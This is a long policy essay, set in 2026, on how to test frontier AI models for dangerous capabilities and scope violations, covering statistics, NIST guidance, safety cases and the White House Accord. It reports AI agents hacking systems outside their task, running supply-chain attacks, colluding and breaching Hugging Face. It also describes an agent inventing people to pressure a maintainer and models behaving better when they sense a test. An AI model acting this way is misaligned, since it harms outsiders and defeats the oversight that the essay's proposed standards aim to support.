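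Contamination can also happen during training. OpenAI found that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but worried that the model had already seen some of the material. It then built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. NIST's testbed guards against this problem by using sequestered data, but it will start with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

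Faulty benchmarks can also make a model look too weak. If a tenth of the tasks have wrong answer keys, a model that answers every task correctly will score only 90%, and a rule with a 95% threshold won't apply to it. Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that a confident, correct agent looked overconfident when the answer key was wrong. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, nearly every agent's confidence matched its results better. A standard should therefore require an audit of the answer key and a way for developers to challenge individual tasks.

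### What ten runs can show

Even with perfect scoring, chance affects the results. Three successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the exact 95% confidence interval). For the newer version's six in ten, the interval is about 26% to 88%. If both versions had the same true rate, near 50%, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version also solved the second range, which is better evidence of improvement.

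How much this uncertainty matters depends on the question. An attacker who can try ten times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once if the true rate is 7%, and is almost certain to if it is 65%, and both prospects are alarming. If a threshold asks only whether a model can do something at all, three successes are enough to show that it can, at least for that range.

It is much harder to show that a model can't do something, or almost never does. Suppose that it fails in some dangerous way with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

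(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p the solution is close to

p ≈ 3/n

A hundred runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 runs if one fails. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that performs a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day on average.

The same formula works for dangerous successes. If a model failed ten times out of ten on a cyber range, its true success rate could still be about 26% (the approximation gives 30% because it is less accurate with so few runs). At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, 30,000 runs of a test as long as Zero Energy would cost around $5 million. They would take more than 50 years one after another, or about three weeks with a thousand copies in parallel. A large company could afford this, but most outside testers could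 not, and few standards would require it for every test.

Running a test more times also doesn't show how a model would do on tasks the test left out. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", how well it would do on all similar questions. If a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy is roughly 72% to 88%. Asking the same 100 questions many more times makes the estimate of benchmark accuracy very precise but leaves much of the uncertainty about generalized accuracy.

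The distinction matters a great deal for cyber ranges, because ten runs of The Last Ones are ten attempts at one question. Even ten thousand runs would reveal almost nothing about a network with a different design. NIST's preferred statistical model estimates how difficult each question is and how much an AI model's results vary between questions and between attempts. It also helps evaluators find questions with odd results, which may be faulty. But the method needs many questions, and the most realistic tests of dangerous capabilities have the fewest.

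A standard can at least require the interval to be reported with the score and apply its threshold to the interval. A requirement that the 95% upper limit be below 5% can be tested, whereas no finite number of failed attempts can prove that a model is unable to take over the network.

### The laboratory trial

For biological weapons, testers often need to know how much a model would help a person, so they need human participants as well as models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of trial that Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons seems to call for. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

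The participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who checked the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

In the trial, four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to making it more than two and a half times as high.

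The result was uncertain mainly because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance would have required roughly 300 to 400 people in each group. The trial's finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that AI doesn't help.

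Some other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses far more of the data than the main result, but it deserves less weight because they hadn't planned it in advance.

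The trial is most useful as a check on written tests. Leading models already beat experts on several biology benchmarks, yet beginners who used them did barely better in the lab than those who didn't, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Anyone relying only on the benchmarks would have overestimated the danger of beginners using those models. But four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, so more skilled users might have got more help from the models. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

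A government could not sensibly require a trial like this before every release, because it lasted eight weeks and the results came out in February 2026, six months after it ended. A standard could require occasional trials, large enough to give useful results when few participants succeed, and use them to calibrate cheaper tests. It should also require the trials to measure partial progress, because when nearly everyone fails at the final step, the success rate shows little about how much closer AI brought them.

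### NIST's guidance

NIST published several voluntary documents on testing in 2026. The most practical is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, whose three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results. NIST announced the draft in January in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments until the end of March.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises the advice. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure and whether the benchmark measures it directly or by proxy. They should consider carefully before giving a model internet access, report the uncertainty, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. A standard could require companies to document most of this. An auditor could then check whether a company recorded its harness, its number of attempts and its rule for handling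 cheating, even without agreeing that the model was safe.

The Princeton researchers think the draft should go further. They tested 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025 while reliability barely improved. Two models can both succeed 70% of the time, but one may always fail on the same tasks, which a user can work around, while the other fails unpredictably. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and worst cases to be reported alongside averages. This is right for a safety standard, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures.

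NIST's later draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests around their own goals. This is useful for a hospital choosing software, but it is a weaker basis for a standard on frontier models, because a regulator can't compare results if each developer designs its own test.

The international guidance has the same gap. NAAIMES (2026), a document on automated testing from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results, how to test safeguards, or the special problems of testing agents. This is understandable, because it is easier to agree on how to run a test than on what a score means. But a regulator needs to know what a score means to decide whether a model may be released. A standard could use NIST's guidance to specify how to measure, but someone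 else would still have to choose the criterion for passing.

### When nobody can rule out the danger

OpenAI faced that choice with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. Without waiting for certainty, it paused internal work with Astra that lacked stricter security, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all use of it as an agent, including in training. The timing mattered because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, not only at release.

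By 1 September the company had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. On the new benchmark of recent flaws, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it turned previously unknown flaws in both into working attacks.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't quite prove that Astra met OpenAI's first criterion, which requires such attacks on "many" critical systems. The company described only a couple. Waiting for more would still have been incautious, because Astra had already shown the ability the threshold was meant to detect.

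A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to act before the evidence is complete. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of missing the danger, and F the cost of a false alarm. Precautions are worth it when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 5%. This calculation assumes that the precautions work, and nobody knows the size of either harm precisely, but it shows why precautions can be justified even when an AI system is probably safe.

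False alarms will be common under a sensible rule. If 10 of 200 models are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 9 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones. About two thirds of the alarms are false, but a flagged model still has about a one-in-three chance of being dangerous, far above 5%. The test also misses one dangerous model, and a stricter test that caught it would usually flag more harmless ones.

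Those false alarms hurt people. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including security work by defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the interruptions could also affect tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and that tasks running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. If the restrictions keep a hospital from finding a flaw that criminals already know about, they make an attack on the hospital more likely.

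Sceptics also point out that earlier warnings didn't come true. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its release. This is a fair reason to doubt that a high score leads quickly to disaster. It is a weaker reason to drop the precautions, because the released models had safeguards, and a few months without a catastrophe would be likely even if the yearly risk were considerable. The sceptics have a stronger case when they suspect companies of exaggerating. Calling a model "too dangerous to release freely" also makes it sound impressive, so a company's own announcement shouldn't settle whether the model is dangerous.

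A false alarm immediately loses the developer sales, while a miss may mainly hurt outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore demand too much proof before it acts, which is a good reason for someone else to set the rule.

The rule also affects how well companies test. If safeguards apply only once someone has demonstrated the danger, a company does best with a few weak tests. It has a reason to pay for good ones if safeguards apply until someone has excluded the danger. But the second rule needs to state how much proof is enough. Nobody can exclude a danger completely, so every model would otherwise stay restricted forever. The rule also needs independent elicitation, because even thirty thousand failed attempts with a poor harness give a precise estimate only of what the model can do with that harness.

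A workable standard would therefore have a third result besides pass and fail, for models that nobody can yet rule out as dangerous. These models would get temporary controls proportionate to the possible harm, such as isolated testing and access for vetted defenders only. The standard would set a deadline for further tests and specify the evidence that would lift the controls. For instance, the upper limit of the model's estimated capability might have to stay below the threshold after an independent team had tried its best to reach it. If the deadline passed without that evidence, the controls would stay, and the developer could apply again with better tests.

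## Testing whether a system stays within its instructions

Measuring Astra's hacking ability, however accurately, does not show whether the model hacks when nobody has asked it to. A model that gets stuck on a task can sometimes make progress by breaking into a computer not mentioned in its instructions. Its tendency to do this is harder to test than its ability.

Testers can check for a capability by asking the model to use it, and one success shows that the model has it. They can't use this method to learn what a model does unasked, because the request changes the situation. A single bad act shows only that the model sometimes behaves that way. How often it will do so in use depends on the situations users put it in, and no list of tests can cover them all.

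### Two tests of Astra with opposite results

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the situation affects whether a model stays within its instructions. In both, testers gave the model a very hard hacking exercise and left open an improper way to get ahead.

OpenAI ran the first test and described it in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The test used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI planted a second copy of the string in the surrounding test software, which the model could get only by attacking a service outside its task. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this honeypot in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

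AISI ran the second, a simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Other language models wrote all the responses from the simulated internet, so Astra could not reach anything real. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

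Astra behaved much better than Sol in one test and much worse in the other. The worse result may partly reflect Astra's greater hacking skill, because AISI's percentages count completed attacks. A less able model could attempt attacks just as often but complete fewer. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

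The wording of the instructions matters at least as much as the choice of test. In an earlier set of AISI's runs, which OpenAI included in the system card, Astra attacked targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Clearer instructions could therefore help anyone who runs such models, but a developer could also get very different results from its own test by changing the wording.

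### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar in emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to, but AI models can develop this behaviour without anyone intending it.

The best-known evidence comes from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a training method meant to stop models from covertly pursuing their own goals. After the training, covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13.0% of tests to 0.4%. But o3 also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test (4.5% of the time, up from 2.3%). When the researchers added or removed such remarks in the models' reasoning, the rate of covert actions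 changed. Some of the drop may therefore be due to o3 getting better at spotting tests.

Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to make a model more capable and included no safety training. Developers therefore can't avoid the problem just by leaving out safety training.

Newer measurements are higher, but they come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. Apollo examined Astra for three days before its release and found that it voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest. GPT-5.5's rate at the same high setting was 27.7%. Apollo rightly concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, which is an unusually modest conclusion for an evaluator whose results looked good for the client.

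More realistic tests help keep models from recognizing that they are being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them from the same point, while another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. OpenAI also gave a model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked Astra's simulated session 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

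In this simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The difference was 57% when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, so awareness of being tested doesn't seem to explain the improvement here. But this check only detects awareness that a model puts into words, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is less reliable evidence than its predecessor's.

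### Turning a promise into a test

In the Accord, six companies promised controls so that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Few people would object to this promise, but nobody could test it as written.

The word "unintended" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whose intention counts. If a man tells a model to break into his neighbour's network, he intends the access but his neighbour doesn't. A workable reading treats access as intended only if both the person who set the task and the owner of the system have agreed to it. In a simulation, the testers play both roles, so they can write down in advance what each has agreed to.

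The table sketches a standard based on that reading. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator could defend others.

| Part | Worked example | What the Accord's wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised scope | Only the machines, accounts and actions listed in the instructions, unless a person with authority adds to them | Whose intention counts, and what a model may do when its instructions are silent |
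| Environment | Full simulation with no route to real systems; hard tasks, some with a tempting way out of scope | The conditions in which the promise must hold |
| System tested | The model alone, and again with the safeguards that customers get | Whether the promise concerns the model or the finished product |
| Number of runs | 3,000, made up of 3 runs in each of 1,000 situations | Any number |
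| Tolerated rate | 95% upper limit below 0.2% for serious breaches | Any rate, including whether one breach breaks the promise |
| Breach | Any attempt to enter or alter a system outside the scope, even if it fails | Whether failed attempts count |

The number of situations matters more than the number of runs. Three thousand clean runs would put the upper limit at 0.1% by the 3/n rule if the runs were independent, but runs of the same situation tend to turn out alike. Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula for the effective number of runs:

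n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per situation, and ρ measures how alike the runs within a situation are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the model commits no breaches:

| Design, 3,000 runs in all | Effective runs | Approximate upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 situations, 3 runs each | 2,143 | 0.14% |
| 100 situations, 30 runs each | 441 | 0.7% |
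| 10 situations, 300 runs each | 49 | 6% |

Only the first design could meet the 0.2% limit, and it would fail after a single breach, which would raise its upper limit to about 0.22%. The correction is rough, and testers would have to assume a value for ρ because they can't estimate it from runs without any breaches. The correction also doesn't cover situations unlike any of the thousand tested. But it shows why a developer that reports thousands of clean runs should have to say how many different situations they came from.

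Tests should count failed attempts as well as successful ones, because whether a model's attempt succeeds depends partly on the target's defences. AISI takes a similar view in its own hacking tests, where it defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). By that definition, every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests.

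Requests for permission are harder to classify. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked before it attacked, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The worked standard would count the request as good behaviour and the attack that followed as a breach, although one could argue that the testers had in effect said yes. A human contractor who got that reply would not conclude that he could plant malicious code in a stranger's software.

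Based on AISI's earlier runs, Astra would fail without safeguards. Even with the more explicit instructions, its rate was 0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%. With safeguards it might pass, since OpenAI designed them to block this kind of behaviour. Both results are useful because customers use the protected product, but the company's own staff and testers sometimes run the model without all its protections, and the worst incidents of 2026 happened during such use.

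The tolerated rate depends more on political judgment than any other number in the table. No finite test can demonstrate a rate of zero. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%, for actions such as using a secret credential without permission. That is well under 0.2%, but at that rate a company running 100,000 such tasks a day would get about 63 serious flags each day. A sensible limit would depend on how many tasks the model will perform and how much damage a breach could do.

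### When tests reached real systems

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents working on difficult ExploitGym problems set by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated in a closed environment, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

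Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI, which was running the test, established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because the safeguards on American models interfered with the analysis.

Other companies then found problems of their own, including Anthropic, which identified four incidents, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models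 breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). To look for more cases, Anthropic later had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

In early August, Nolan reported a similar failure at Meta. The testing company Irregular had misconfigured an evaluation, accidentally giving Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and the model breached another company's systems. Google and China's Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

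AISI's own failure is the best documented and in some ways the most worrying, because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

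Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to do so. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told not to. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within its scope. The error is at most a partial excuse, since the agent behaved the same way in runs where it had everything it needed.

The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. The result of 10 out of 122 therefore doesn't establish a failure rate of 8%. AISI cautions that it can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

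Follow-up work published on 23 October is more informative about the model itself. Anthropic restarted several models from a particular point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). All the models faced the same situation, so the open internet connection and the faulty instructions can't account for the difference.

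AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked, the model often agreed that going ahead would be harmful, then did so anyway. In its reasoning, it tended to conclude wrongly that the target was simulated. AISI calls this motivated reasoning because the errors always allowed the model to continue.

Evaluation awareness can therefore lead a model to behave better in a test than it would in real use, or to attack real people it mistakes for part of a test. The second risk weakens a common defence of Astra's results in AISI's simulations, that it attacked only because it had noticed the targets were fake. This may be true, and AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its findings. But if a model stops avoiding harm whenever it concludes that nothing is real, its safety depends on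 that conclusion always being correct.

### Requirements for the test environment

Tests of frontier models can now injure outsiders, a risk that is small when a carmaker tests brakes on a closed track. A standard for these models therefore has to cover the test site as well as the test. Each failure in 2026 suggests a requirement.

| What went wrong | Who was testing | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
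| A configuration error connected the model to the internet | Partners of Anthropic and Meta | Someone other than the builder checks for routes out before the first run and after every change |
| Agents misused internet access they had on purpose | AISI | No access by default; any exception needs a written reason and a list of permitted addresses |
| General security monitoring caught the activity days after it began | AISI | Monitoring of each run as it happens, with the power to stop it |
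| Agents communicated or used what earlier agents had left | OpenAI, AISI | Separation between agents, and a clean environment for every run |
| The instructions were false or made the task look impossible | Anthropic's partner, AISI | A check that the task has a solution within scope and that the model's instructions are true |

AISI has adopted the second and third requirements itself and is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified. It also recommends that containment not depend on the model complying with its limits. The duties should apply to whoever runs the test, because outside contractors made the errors at Anthropic and Meta, and a rule that bound only developers might not cover contractors.

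The last requirement conflicts with good behavioural testing, because models are most likely to cheat on hard or impossible tasks. Capability and behavioural tests should therefore be separate. A capability test that uses any real network should have a solvable task and an explicit scope. A behavioural test can use impossible tasks and vague instructions, provided that everything is simulated. A simulated environment is the safest kind, but also one of the easiest to recognise as a test. Astra sometimes noticed inaccuracies in AISI's simulated internet.

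Configuration errors will still happen, so no single precaution is enough. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the error in AISI's Zero Energy range harmed nobody because the network was simulated and AISI had kept internet access off.

### Safety cases

The worked test can show how often a model breaks one kind of rule. A decision to release the model depends on many such tests and on safeguards, access rules and the harm that remains. Some industries make such decisions using a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AISI (2026) uses the term for training as well as deployment, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers development. This wider scope is useful here because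 many of the failures above happened before public release.

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. The alignment part of OpenAI's September system card for Astra contains all three and shows where a reviewer could object, although OpenAI didn't present the card as a formal safety case.

OpenAI's main claim is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if this is true, it is a low bar, because Sol attacked the honeypot in more than half of its runs. A regulator would need an absolute claim, for example that Astra, with the safeguards customers get, will try to enter outside systems in less than a stated share of tasks.

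The evidence for OpenAI's claim is extensive. Besides the honeypot and the coding simulation, the company tested whether models respect warnings such as a denied login. Sol looked for another way to do what was forbidden in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated office work, Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4%. Under the default rules about asking users for approval, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%, so the improvement is smaller in the product people actually use.

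A reviewer could look for errors in such figures and for contrary evidence. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, does both, with mixed success. It rightly stresses AISI's finding that Astra attacked in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. It also cites a test by Apollo in which models falsified data, and gives Sol's rate as 0.36% against Astra's 0.17%, only a twofold improvement. But the system card gives Sol's result as 36 of 100 runs, or 36%, and Astra's as 17 of 10,000, roughly a 200-fold improvement. The counts make the card's figure more credible, which is why a safety case should always include them.

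The argument is the weakest part. OpenAI reasons that because it built several of the tests after Astra's training had finished, good results are some evidence that the training carries over to new situations. This reasoning is fair but limited, because OpenAI designed the honeypot in response to the Hugging Face attack, and a test modelled on a past incident may miss new kinds of failure. AISI also found its supply-chain problem by imitating recent incidents, and it calls detecting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question". A reviewer should therefore ask what limits the damage if the model does something nobody tested for, and how anyone knows that those protections work.

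OpenAI improved its argument on 9 September, six days after the release, by adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI deserves credit for the addition, but a reviewer would have asked for it before the release.

Safety cases have a serious drawback compared with a brake test. The developer writes them to persuade, and two competent reviewers can read the same case and disagree. A standard could reduce this problem by using safety cases to add judgement to test results, not to replace them. It could require every case to include fixed tests like the one above, a section on contrary evidence, and a list of changes that would make the case invalid, such as a new model version or wider access to tools. Reviewers should also be able to run their own tests.

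### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI has shown that a company can act on behavioural evidence without being legally required to. In late September 2026 it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision specifically to supply-chain attacks, which is plausible but goes beyond Reuters' account.

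The decision deserves some credit, because delaying a flagship product is expensive and the reported reason was the model's conduct rather than its capabilities. By then OpenAI also required new Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff could use them widely. So the company has something like a behavioural standard, with a consequence for failing it.

OpenAI's published material on Astra gives no pass criterion. The alignment section of the system card reports many rates of misbehaviour but sets no limit on any of them. OpenAI put the original Astra on sale knowing about AISI's 12% result, but did not put 6.1 on sale. 6.1 may have done much worse in the same tests, OpenAI may have become stricter in the meantime, or it may have relied on safeguards for Astra that it no longer trusted for a stronger model. Each would be a reasonable ground for treating the two models differently,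 but they imply different standards.

GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by mid-November, about two weeks before AISI published its Zero Energy results, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said the public version had stricter safeguards than the one AISI tested. Those safeguards may well be enough, but they don't resolve the concern about the model's own behaviour that stopped 6.1. A public standard would require OpenAI to publish the test that 6.1 failed and 6.2's score on it, so customers could tell whether the model had improved or the company had relaxed its criterion.

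## Company controls and independent audits under the White House accord

OpenAI decided by itself that GPT-6.1 Astra should not go on sale and that GPT-6.2 Astra could. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves such decisions to the companies but asks them to let others check the controls behind those decisions. Its signatories promise "four layers of controls and audits", an arrangement similar to the one used in corporate finance.

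President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though both had joined President Biden's commitments in 2023. They train their own models and rent out much of the computing power that other developers use, so the Accord leaves out a large part of the industry.

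Trump signed the Accord and called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it imposes no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. The Accord therefore places no obligations on the federal government.

### The four layers

The Tribune quotes the commitments at length. The table describes each layer's inputs, the outputs it should produce, and what a company would still have to decide.

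| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | What the text leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Warnings of problems, and limits on what models can reach | Which models count, which results are alarming, and what the company must do about them |
| Internal team | Records of how the controls performed | A finding on whether they work as intended, and repairs | Whom the team reports to, and whether it can stop a training run or a release |
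| External auditor or evaluator | Whatever access the company grants | An outside assessment of the same question | Qualifications, independence, methods, frequency and publication |
| Independent board committee | Reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors | Oversight, and repairs | Who counts as independent, and what the committee must do about a serious finding |

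The controls are supposed to start during training, earlier than under most laws and bills, which apply at release. But the companies mostly promise to "monitor" their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, so a company could keep training a model it had found to be dangerous without breaking that promise. The clause about hacking is stronger because it requires a result, although the word "unintended" makes it hard to test whether a company has achieved that result.

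The internal team must find out whether the controls work and make sure that any problems get fixed. These jobs conflict because a team that has overseen a repair has a reason to report that the repair succeeded.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two professions. An auditor compares what a company does with written criteria, while an evaluator tests the model. A company can keep its promise by hiring either one, even though a good auditor may know little about eliciting a model's abilities and a good evaluator may never have checked whether a company follows its own procedures.

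The board committee looks like the strongest layer, because directors can overrule managers who want to release a model too soon, but its strength depends on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. The Accord requires the committee to ensure that problems are "remediated", but doesn't mention holding back a model until they are. OpenAI went further in 2024, when it announced that an independent safety committee of its board could delay a release.

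### The December milestones

The Accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when members of the Super Intelligence Force met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. Their technical controls have no deadline, but by the same date the companies will announce what the White House called "a roadmap and timeline" for them (quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026).

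Two more milestones fall on 31 January 2027. The companies "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls" by then. The White House worded the second milestone less firmly, saying each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by that day to review compliance with the Accord. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) applies "will aim" to every milestone, but the White House's statement uses it only for the committee meeting.

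Each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. This could be useful if the auditor comments on the drafts, but it would later be reviewing its own advice. There is also no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor who wanted to see the controls working under the new standards for six months could not start judging the results until the end of July 2027, and several generations of models may come out before then.

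The hacking clause changed too. In September the companies promised that models would not access systems in "unintended" ways, but in December "unintended" was replaced with "unexpected". If a developer's model had already broken into other companies' computers, another break-in would arguably not be unexpected, so the December promise might not cover it. Probably nobody meant to weaken the promise, but an auditor would need to know which word to use.

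Deadlines make the Accord easier to check. Any of the six companies that cannot name its auditors on 1 January will have missed a date it agreed to. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, which is fair because the Accord originally had no dates.

### How audits of financial controls work

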